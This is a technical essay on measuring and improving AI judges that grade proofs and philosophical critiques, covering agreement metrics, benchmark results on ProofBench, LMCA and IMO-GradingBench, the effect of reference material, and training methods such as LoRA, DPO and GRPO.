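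A real judge can also do better than another on tau-b and worse on MAE. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher tau-b on ProofBench than o3 (0.529 against 0.502), but its MAE was 1.342 against o3's 0.964, partly because its marks were 0.63 points too high on average. When Ma and colleagues removed the reference solution, Gemini's MAE improved to 1.142, but its tau-b fell to 0.488.

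The right measure of agreement depends on what the judge is for. To pick the best of 16 proofs, a judge has to rank them correctly, and marking all 16 two points too high does no harm. MAE and bias matter more when the judge's scores have to mean roughly what an expert's do, as when testing whether a model can write a critique worth 0.9.

### Hedging and easy items

A judge can lower its squared error without knowing anything more about the solutions. Suppose every reference grade is 0 or 1 and the judge picks the right one 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. If it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, it is wrong by 0.2 in 80% of cases and by 0.8 in the rest:

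$$0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.032+0.128=0.16.$$

In general, if the reference grade is 1 with probability *p*, an answer of *q* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. With absolute error, hedging makes the score worse. The cautious answers (0.2 and 0.8) have an average error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the extreme ones (0 and 1). A cautious answer is useful to someone who reads the grade as an expected value, but here it doesn't change how the solutions are ranked.

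A very weak judge does best on squared error by giving every solution the same middling grade. When Cooper and colleagues tested models on LMCA in 2025, only a few of the strongest had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. A judge that gives every critique the same grade can also score well or badly depending on which grade it gives. Giving 0.6 instead of 0.3 adds about 0.09 to the mean squared error, though neither judge can distinguish good critiques from bad ones.

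This affected the 2025 results. Besides the ranking error, Cooper and colleagues used a weighted average of absolute differences across their rubric. The weights are 0.5 for the overall rating, 0.2 for the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. If the expert rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, with equal weight, because the other ratings mean little when nobody can follow the argument. Using the product avoids penalising harmless disagreements about how to divide credit between centrality and strength. The two raters who divided it so differently for the approval-voting critique are only 0.013 apart on this measure.

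GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a ranking error of 0.152, not much better than the 0.173 for random ratings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.115. On the weighted average of differences, GPT-5 nano matched or slightly beat Gemini, at 0.312 against 0.319, probably just because its ratings were at about the right general level.

More data can make this problem worse if the new items are easy. Suppose a text has one good critique, which the expert rates 1, and two bad ones, rated 0.05. Judge C gives the good one 1 and the bad ones 0.2. Judge D gives all three 0.05. Judge C's MAE is 0.1 and judge D's is 0.32, which seems right, since D gave the only good critique a low score. Now suppose we add seven more bad critiques, and the expert and both judges give them the same scores as the first two. Judge C's MAE rises to 0.135 and D's falls to 0.095. The expert's grades for the new critiques are correct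 and both judges score them low, but together they outweigh the one good critique, which only C scored highly. This couldn't happen on a multiple-choice test, because both judges would get full marks on every easy question.

Ranking measures have a version of the same problem. If nine of ten critiques are bad, 36 of the 45 pairs contain only bad critiques. When the expert's ratings of those nine differ by only a hundredth or two, tau depends mostly on whether the judge reproduces these tiny differences. LMCA gives such pairs almost no weight, but still includes them in the number of pairs it divides by, so they pull every judge's error towards zero. An error of 0.08 on one set may therefore be worse than 0.10 on another, so it is useful to compare a judge's error with that of random ratings on the same set.

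### Pass or fail

Sometimes only a decision matters. A team collecting correct proofs as training data wants to know which ones pass, and doesn't care whether a failed proof deserved 1 point or 2. For a pass mark *t*, pass/fail agreement is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i\ge t \text{ exactly when } y_i\ge t\}.$$

With a pass mark of 0.7 in the opening example, the expert passes only the first critique. Judge B agrees with the expert on all three critiques, but judge A fails all three and so agrees on only two. Lowering A's pass mark to, say, 0.55 would fix this.

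Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a set of 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs, IMO-GradingBench, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tests judges on it with a pass mark of 6 out of 7. In a random sample of 200 proofs, so few passed that a judge could reach 71.5% agreement by failing everything. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.5%, which looks less impressive next to that figure. *Cohen's kappa* makes the correction explicit:

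$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge passed the same number of proofs but chose them at random. Kappa is 0 for a judge that fails every proof and was 0.716 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Neither figure separates proofs wrongly passed from proofs wrongly failed. On all 1,000 proofs, Gemma-4-31B agreed with the experts 80.1% of the time. It passed 95.3% of the proofs that the experts passed (its *recall*), but the experts passed only 64.0% of the proofs that it passed (its *precision*). DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts 87.3% of the time, with precision and recall both about 81%. Gemma would be a poor choice for collecting correct proofs. But it ranked the proofs about as well as DeepSeek did (their Spearman correlations with the experts' grades were 0.741 and 0.732), so its problem was that it passed too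 many of them.

A judge can also agree well with human pass/fail decisions but less well with how humans rank the solutions. In the sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B were statistically indistinguishable on pass/fail agreement, but Opus had the higher Spearman correlation, 0.715 against 0.623. All these judges could give only scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7, so none could exactly match an expert who gives a proof 3 points.

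Measured agreement also depends on where the boundaries between grades lie. If a pass/fail boundary separates 4 from 6, a judge that gives a proof 6 when an expert gave it 4 has wrongly passed it. Luong and colleagues instead sort the grades into four categories (7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0), so the same two grades match.

### Single proofs and whole models

A benchmark doesn't need every grade to be right if the errors cancel in each model's average. Luong and colleagues tested this with IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced problems that is unrelated to ProofBench. Their automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The grader and human experts graded the same 840 proofs, one per problem from each of 14 public models.

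The models' average grades from the automatic grader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. When Luong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the advanced problems with 170 internal systems, built during their preparations for the 2025 IMO, the correlation was 0.87.

The grader was less dependable on individual proofs. It sometimes missed serious logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs because they used an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues recommend that people check its grades when a single grade matters.

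Results were much lower on IMO-GradingBench, which scores judges proof by proof. Of the five judges tested, o3 chose the right category most often, for 54.0% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for guessing. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO chose the right category for 50.2% but had a smaller MAE, 18.4% of the scale against o3's 20.2%. A judge that always chose the right category would still have an MAE of 3.9%, because the conversion from categories back to points is only approximate.

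It would be wrong to put the whole contrast down to averaging. The judges on IMO-GradingBench had only the problem and the proof, without the reference solution and guidelines that the automatic grader had. Still, averaging explains a good deal. Suppose a judge's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7. Over 30 proofs, the error in a model's average has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. If the experts' averages for the models have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected correlation is roughly

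$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+0.37^2}}.$$

For *s* = 1 this is 0.94, close to the value Luong and colleagues found, and the judge's grade for each proof is typically off by 2 points.

The expected correlation also depends on which models one compares. With *s* = 0.2, the formula gives only 0.48 for the same judge. On the advanced problems, the public models scored from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available points, and almost any judge could tell the weakest from the strongest. But o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 17.6% and 20.5%, a spread of 0.2 points out of 7. The judge in this example couldn't rank those four reliably, and even experts might need more than 30 problems to do so. The lower correlation for the internal systems may have a similar explanation, if systems from one project are more alike than models from different companies.

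Averaging doesn't remove an error that a judge makes on all of one model's work. Ma and colleagues gave an o3 judge a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it marked o3's own proofs 0.37 points too low on average and Gemini's 0.31 points too high. This overstates Gemini's score relative to o3's by 0.68 points, however many problems one adds. Gemini as a judge marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's 0.09 too low. A high correlation across models doesn't rule out such errors for particular models, and it is unaffected by an error that is the same for every model.

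### Where judges stand on LMCA

In the September 2025 results, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error on LMCA, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The margins of error were about 0.017, too large to tell which of the three was best. All three still did noticeably worse than the experts. On the rubric-based measure, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's ratings.

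The LMCA score has since changed to the Pearson correlation that Epoch AI publishes, multiplied by 100, so the estimated ceiling of 0.85 becomes 85. A correlation over the whole dataset includes texts that have only one critique, and it doesn't penalise a judge whose ratings are consistently too high.

A judge may be able to gain some of its score by predicting ratings from a critique's style, without following the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that model-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak and that the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong.

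LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026 in collaboration with Anthropic. Two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. For instance, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The team estimates that the index has a ceiling of 91, which a model would reach by scoring 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91).

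Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first on August 10, 2026, with an index of 73.6 ± 2.1. The index also includes DTBench and ACCoRD, so it gives only a rough estimate of how Opus 5 did on LMCA. The leading models score near the maximum on DTBench. If Opus 5 scored between 90 and 100 there, its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD was between 67 and 70, with LMCA counting for three quarters of that average. Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index, even though the team used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 refused to answer.

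Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. The best LMCA scores are still well below 85. Extending the trend, the team loosely expects LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. From then on, noise in the ratings will make it hard to tell whether a new judge is better. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues planned to keep the ceiling above the best models' scores by adding harder arguments and rechecking or double-rating more critiques, but the number of ratings per critique has not risen since.

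## Choosing the judge's model, instructions and reference material

To choose a judge's model, reference material and instructions, a builder can treat each combination of the three as a candidate, test every candidate on a graded set, and keep the best. Ma and colleagues write this as

$$c^*=\arg\min_{c\in\mathbb C}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,s,y)\in D}L\big(\mathcal E_c(p,s),\,y\big),$$

where $\mathbb C$ is the set of candidates, *D* is the graded set, and each item in *D* consists of a problem *p*, a solution *s* and a reference grade *y*. $\mathcal E_c(p,s)$ is the grade that candidate *c* gives, and *L* measures the error, for example as the absolute difference. The formula picks the candidate with the lowest average error.

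The winner's measured error is usually lower than its true error. Suppose ten candidates all have a true mean absolute error of 1.0, and chance shifts each measured error with a standard deviation of 0.06. This is about the uncertainty in Ma and colleagues' best figure for o3. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured errors will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, or about 0.91. On new proofs, the winner's error will go back to about 1.0. In practice the effect is smaller, because all the candidates grade the same proofs and their chance errors are therefore partly shared. But the winner still needs a second test on items that weren't used to choose it.

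The experiment with 464 new proofs is a partial second test of Ma and colleagues' judge. The kinds of reference material they compared ranked in the same order as on ProofBench. However, the problems were probably not new, because the proofs answer 29 problems from 2025 and ProofBench has exactly 29 problems from that year.

A judge's measured error applies to the whole combination of model, instructions and reference material, including easily overlooked details such as the token limit. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests models as judges on LMCA with its own version of the rubric prompt, and warns that its errors are not comparable with the published ones. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response was enough for the Gemma models, but most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses ran out of tokens before reaching a rating, so the team reran the Qwen models with a limit of 4,096.

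### What mattered on ProofBench

Ma and colleagues tested six models, each with a reference solution and a marking scheme, with only one of the two, and with neither. These are the mean absolute errors, in points out of 7:

| Model | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.069 | 1.330 | 1.680 |
| GPT-5 | 1.055 | 1.018 | 1.400 | 1.708 |
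| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.142 | 1.910 | 2.107 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.298 | 2.736 | 2.842 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.234 | 1.504 | 1.914 |
| GPT-4o | 2.197 | 1.827 | 2.371 | 3.001 |

Reference material helped every model, and the marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. When o3 was given both, its bias fell from +0.92 to almost zero.

The other five models did best with the marking scheme alone. When Ma and colleagues added the reference solution, every model's average mark rose by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. With only the scheme, o3 marked 0.38 points too low, so the rise brought its bias close to zero. GPT-5 went from slightly too strict to slightly too generous, and the remaining four were already too generous. The result for o3 is therefore partly luck, and combining the scheme with the solution may not suit another model.

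Ma and colleagues also compared three styles of instruction, always giving the judge both documents. The flexible style tells the judge to follow the marking scheme but give equal credit for valid alternative approaches. The strict style tells it to penalise any departure from the scheme, and the basic style gives little guidance on how to use the material. The flexible style was best for o3, with an error of 0.964, against 1.039 for basic and 1.095 for strict. The strict style was best for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, with errors about 0.1 lower than with the flexible style.

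Strict instructions lowered all three models' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, which makes a judge more accurate if it marks too high and less accurate otherwise. This is a simpler explanation than Ma and colleagues' suggestion that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly while weaker ones need firmer guidance. Strict instructions also made all three models slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Subtracting a constant from Gemini's marks would have reduced its bias without worsening its rankings.

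Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, then the reference material, then the instructions. Instructions clearly come last, but the order of the other two depends on which models one compares. GPT-4o, the only one of the six that isn't a reasoning model, does worse with a marking scheme than o3 does without any reference material. The other five differ by at most 0.40 points when given both documents, while the right reference material lowers each model's error by at least 0.68. o4-mini with a marking scheme is a much better judge than o3 without one. So someone who already has a strong reasoning model will probably gain more by writing marking schemes than by switching models.

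A weak model may not be able to use reference material. With a marking scheme, the error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 3.95 to 3.19 points, but the model still marked proofs more than 3 points too high on average.

The choice of model clearly matters most on LMCA, which has no marking schemes or reference solutions. When Cooper and colleagues gave every model the same simple prompt in 2025, the ranking errors of the best and worst models differed by 0.094. Switching between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model changed the error by at most 0.015. The later results in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fit this pattern, since Claude Opus 4.8 ranked critiques better without writing an analysis than Qwen 3.6-27B did with one.

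### Judging problems the judge can't solve

Without reference material, o3 overrated weak proofs in particular, marking those that the experts had scored from 0 to 2 about 1.7 points too high on average. For proofs that the experts had scored from 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points less without the material than with it. Ma and colleagues think a judge can't measure how far a proof has got without a route to the solution to compare it with.

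Of the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the material differed most, by at least 4 points, 80% had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. One proof of a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some values. Without the material, o3 judged the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points, but with the material it found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point.

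Any unreliable judge would show some of this pattern, because it can only mark a worthless proof too high and a perfect proof too low. But o3's own ability seems to matter too. Without reference material, o3 marked proofs an average of 1.4 points too high on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this connection more directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They left out the 14% of responses with no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges, so the team knew whether each judge could answer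 each question itself.

In the pairwise test, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair with one right and one wrong. These are the values of Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o's agreement with the experts:

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

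The last column shows that GPT-4o graded responses well even on questions it had answered incorrectly, once it had a correct answer to compare them with. The main reason it graded them worse without one is therefore unlikely to be that these questions are harder and their responses harder for any judge to grade. A good reference can also make up for a weaker model. With expert-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without them.

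The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues tested the five judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The judges' average kappa was 0.69 with expert-written references, 0.61 with expert-checked answers from GPT-4o, 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with references that the team had edited to contain a mistake, so a subtly wrong reference is worse than none. Mistakes also occur in practice, as 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

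Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least check model-written references, which takes less work than writing them. This works only where some model can produce a correct answer. An expert may still have to write the reference for the hardest questions, where a judge most needs help.

### Material that only the judge sees

If the judge has a solution that the generator doesn't, it can grade work it couldn't have produced. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, call such material privileged information. Besides reference solutions, it can include guidelines for a particular question, search results, descriptions of an image, and earlier ratings.

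The study's hardest test used competition problems from the Olympiad part of the MathOdyssey dataset. Human experts made 136 pairwise comparisons between models' solutions, and five judges made the same comparisons with and without a reference solution. With the reference solution, every judge's correlation with the experts rose, by between 0.18 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most and reached 0.71, the highest of the five.

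However, a simple program that checked only the final answers, and declared a tie when both were right or both were wrong, reached 0.60. Only three of the five judges did better, even with the full solution. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing the final answer, which wouldn't help with a problem that already states what has to be proved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written one of the two solutions in every comparison. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues found that reference material made judges less inclined to favour long or heavily formatted responses, but not less inclined to favour their own.

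That separate test used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered the questions, and about five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers. Zhou and colleagues then gave the judge different combinations of material. These are the correlations of Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts with the crowdworkers' average:

| Material | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.275 |
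| Guideline | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.638 |

The guideline in their example prompt is a single sentence saying that conciseness is good when a response is correct. For the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, the guideline alone barely changed the correlation (0.283 against 0.280), but it raised the correlation from 0.492 to 0.571 when the judge also had the reference answer. That makes sense, because a judge can't reward concise correct answers if it doesn't know which answers are correct. A builder who tests each kind of material separately could therefore throw out a useful instruction.

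### When the judge and the graders share a document

On ProofBench, the judge reads the same marking scheme that the experts had when they graded. Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving o3 different schemes along with the reference solution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro generated new schemes from the same prompt as the originals, o3's error rose from 0.964 to 1.156. With schemes that o3 had written, it was 1.196.

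The new Gemini schemes came from the same model and prompt as the originals, so they are probably about as good. The error is probably higher because they distribute the points differently. A partial proof might earn 3 points under one reasonable scheme and 4 under another. The ranking of proofs was no worse with the new schemes, with a tau-b of 0.515 against 0.502 for the originals.

The error of 0.964 therefore measures how closely o3 follows the experts when both use the same grading scheme. That is the right figure for a contest in which human graders and model judges will share a scheme. If the human graders will use a different scheme from the judge's, an error of about 1.16 is a better forecast. Reference material lowered o3's error by 0.72 points in total, and about 0.19 of that depended on having the experts' own scheme.

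The Vibe-Eval results may have a similar problem, because the crowdworkers had the reference answers too. If a reference answer omits a valid alternative, the crowdworkers and the judge may both reject that alternative, and their agreement will make the judge seem accurate when it is wrong.

A marking scheme can also cause mistakes. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs that their final judge had marked very differently from the experts. Some proofs earned too many points because their structure matched the scheme, even though their central claim was false. Others lost points twice for one error, once for missing a step in the scheme and again under a general deduction for major errors.

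### Rated examples in the prompt

Graded solutions can also serve as examples in the judge's prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. Cooper and colleagues use it to measure how well models write critiques. For example, if an LMCA position already has three rated critiques and a model writes a fourth, the judge receives the rubric and the three critiques with their ratings, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues describe these ratings as fairly accurate but give no figure.

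Examples about the same position can do much more than show the judge how generous to be. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the objection that the first premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument contains an "ought". Cooper and colleagues say that models often fail this way, by reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. According to another critique of the argument, the "ought" is in the second premise, because saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, is already a moral claim. Three experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Including the critique and its ratings in the prompt would show the judge where the argument fails, much as a reference solution would. In their 2025 experiments, Cooper and colleagues found that few-shot prompting made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some but not all of these failures.

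One could measure the benefit by hiding the expert's rating of one critique at a time, showing the judge the other rated critiques of the same position, and comparing the judge's rating with the expert's. This requires at least two rated critiques per position, which 279 of the first 442 positions had. Many positions had only bad critiques, and a judge that reads three bad examples might be more likely to rate the fourth as bad. Examples also make every prompt longer, which makes every grade more expensive.

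The prompt can be shorter if a model first turns the examples into written rules. Zhou and colleagues did this for the chat and safety sections of RewardBench, a benchmark on which judges pick the better of two responses. For each of ten groups of prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro read 20 rated responses and wrote guidelines for the whole group. The guidelines for one group, harmless questions that sound dangerous, include a warning against responses that treat blowing up a balloon as a matter of explosives. With the guidelines, Gemini's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.6% on the chat section and from 87.5% to 94.7% on the safety section. Zhou and colleagues used each group's guidelines on every prompt in the group, apparently including the prompts from which the guidelines were written, so accuracy on new prompts may be a little lower.

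## Training a judge on graded solutions

Builders can also train the judge on graded solutions, but these usually include only the grade, not the reasoning a good judge would use to reach it. Researchers deal with this in three ways. Some train the judge to output only a grade. Others have a model write many analyses, then train the judge on those that reach the right verdict. Still others use reinforcement learning and reward the judge for grades close to the reference grade.

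### Predicting the grade alone

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trains Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings in LMCA. The judge's rating is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and it writes no analysis.

The team trained the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original 27 billion parameters fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank, here 16, is the shorter dimension of each. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, the correction has 160,000 parameters, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself.

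The simplest training target would be the digit nearest to the expert's rating. Suppose that digit is 6. A judge that gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly then has a loss of 4.50, and so does a judge that gives 0 a probability of 0.9. But a 5 is nearly right, and another expert might have chosen it. The team therefore trains the judge towards a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. The loss is

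$$-\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k\log p_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{e^{-(k-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9}e^{-(j-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}},$$

where $p_k$ is the judge's probability for digit *k*, $q_k$ is the target probability, *μ* is the expert's rating on the digit scale, and *σ* sets the width of the curve. For a rating of 6 and a width of 1, chosen here for illustration, the main target probabilities are:

| Digit | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
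|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.004 |

The judge that favours 5 now has a loss of 3.44, while the one that favours 0 still has a loss of 4.50.

Another simple method would compare only the judge's average with the expert's rating. If the expert's rating were 6, a judge could then get a perfect score by putting half its probability on 3 and half on 9. But small changes in the critique could shift that judge's rating substantially. Moving a tenth of the probability from 3 to 9 would raise the rating by 0.6, whereas moving a tenth from 5 to 7 would add only 0.2 for a judge split between those two digits. The Gaussian target discourages the wide split. A judge that puts 0.49 on 3, 0.49 on 9 and 0.0025 on every other digit has a loss of 5.94, while the lowest possible loss is 1.42.

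The bell curve distorts ratings at the ends of the scale. There is no digit above 9, so when the expert rates a solution 9, the target's average is only about 8.5. This pulls the best and worst ratings towards the middle but leaves their order unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the ranking error, which is the team's main measure.

After three passes through the training critiques, the judge improved on all five divisions of the data. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each Claude model's rating was an average from three full written analyses of the critique, whereas the trained judge produced a single digit.

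Three passes were too few. On one of the divisions, the error on test critiques was 0.0758 after three passes and 0.0532 after twelve, and a measure of how closely the judge's ratings fitted the training ratings was 0.20 and 0.98 respectively. The judge did better on new items after the longer run, even though such a close fit often means that a model has memorised its training items and will do worse on new ones. The team tried the longer run on only one division, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

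Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. One set of test items includes 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or less:

| Author of the critique | Number | Average rating before training | Share at 0.9 or above, before | Share at 0.9 or above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have rated model-written critiques highly because it treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. The choice of items may also have contributed, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some model-written critiques that other judges had overrated. Training could have lowered these ratings simply by teaching the judge to mark down model-written prose. However, the judge kept most of its advantage when the team reworded the critiques, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

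A few hundred critiques are hardly enough to teach a model philosophy. The team thinks the model could already judge arguments better than its prompted ratings suggested, and that training brought this ability out. I find this plausible, because much of what the judge had to learn was the grading standard that a well-written critique should get almost no credit if it refutes nothing.

However, a judge that outputs only a digit gives no reasons that a person could check or a generator could use to find out what to fix.

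### Learning from analyses that reach the right verdict

Training a judge to explain its grades requires written analyses, which experts rarely produce. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution. Another model, the teacher, writes several analyses of each item, each ending in a verdict. The researchers label an analysis right if its verdict matches the reference grade and wrong if it doesn't. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the right analyses.

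Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the wrong ones. It takes a right analysis *y*⁺ and a wrong analysis *y*⁻ of the same item *x* and lowers the loss

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta m}\right),\qquad m=\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)},$$

where *p* is the probability under the judge in training, $p_0$ is the probability before training, and *β* controls how far the judge may move from its starting point. At first *p* equals $p_0$, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training raises *m* by making the right analysis more likely relative to the wrong one. With *β* = 0.1, the loss is down to 0.31 when *m* reaches 10.

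Singh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and a combination of the two on three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The judges had to pick the correct response from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to questions with known answers. Neither method was consistently better. Judges trained with DPO gained more from training responses by newer generators, while those trained with SFT usually lost less accuracy on new questions.

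Both methods select analyses by their verdicts, so they also keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. This is common when only two verdicts are possible. If a model guesses and writes four analyses of an item, the chance that at least one reaches the right verdict is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Nearly every item on which the model guesses can therefore still supply an analysis for training.

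Items that the model confidently gets wrong usually drop out of the training data. If only one analysis in 100 reaches the right verdict, four attempts have about a 4% chance of producing a usable one. The judge then can't learn from the items it most consistently misjudges. DPO also drops items on which every analysis is right, because it needs a wrong one for the comparison.

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of filtering to 2.5 million graded items. They trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on five tasks: comparing two responses, rating one response, finding wrong steps, and checking an answer with or without a reference answer. About 1.4 million items came from existing datasets with grades from people or strong models. The team produced the rest mostly by collecting up to 20 responses per question from a pool of 12 generators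 and grading them against known answers. It also made faulty examples by adding errors, such as an extra argument, to correct function calls.

The team had the judge write its own training text instead of taking it from a teacher. The procedure for each batch of items was:

1. The current judge writes four judgments of each item.
2. The team picks one at random from those with the right verdict, or drops the item if there are none.
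3. The judge trains on the selected judgments, and the updated judge moves on to the next batch.

Xu and colleagues say they made this choice because a teacher's text differs from what the judge would write itself, which can make imitation work badly, and because reinforcement learning takes too much computation for millions of items. However, they first trained FARE-8B's base model on data from a teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

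For a fixed share of the selected judgments, the team removed the analysis and kept only the verdict, so the judges can also answer directly. The team also ordered the items in each batch from easiest to hardest, based on how many of the four judgments were right. This order hardly affected how well the judges compared responses, but it made a large difference to how well they found wrong steps.

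These are the results for FARE-20B, its starting model gpt-oss-20B, and GPT-5:

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench: picking the correct response | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| When2Call: judging the use of tools | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard: checking against a reference answer | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

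On JudgeBench and When2Call, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

The training helped most with tool use and step-by-step checking, where FARE-20B roughly matched GPT-5. It helped much less on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two plausible answers. The larger gpt-oss-120B scored 70.3 on JudgeBench without this training. Millions of graded items can teach a judge how to do a task, but they don't seem to make up well for an inability to solve the problem being judged.

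A small training set can still improve a judge that has already been trained on a large one. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs of programming responses. FARE-20B was already 11.7 points ahead of gpt-oss-20B at judging the quality of test cases for programs, and the extra training added another 10.5 points.

### Rewarding the right grade

In reinforcement learning, the judge also writes its own analyses, but no one has to sort them into a training set first. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, most of which ask for proofs. A model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample of the results as 0, 0.5 or 1. An analysis in the required format earns a reward of 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematician's score and *s′* is the judge's. Any other output earns nothing. Because the reward depends on the absolute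 error, the judge has little reason to hedge.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same input. Suppose the mathematician gave a proof 0.5 and the judge writes four analyses with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75. GRPO makes the first two analyses more likely, because their rewards are above the average, and the last two less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, the judge would have learned nothing from this proof, so GRPO, like filtering, doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

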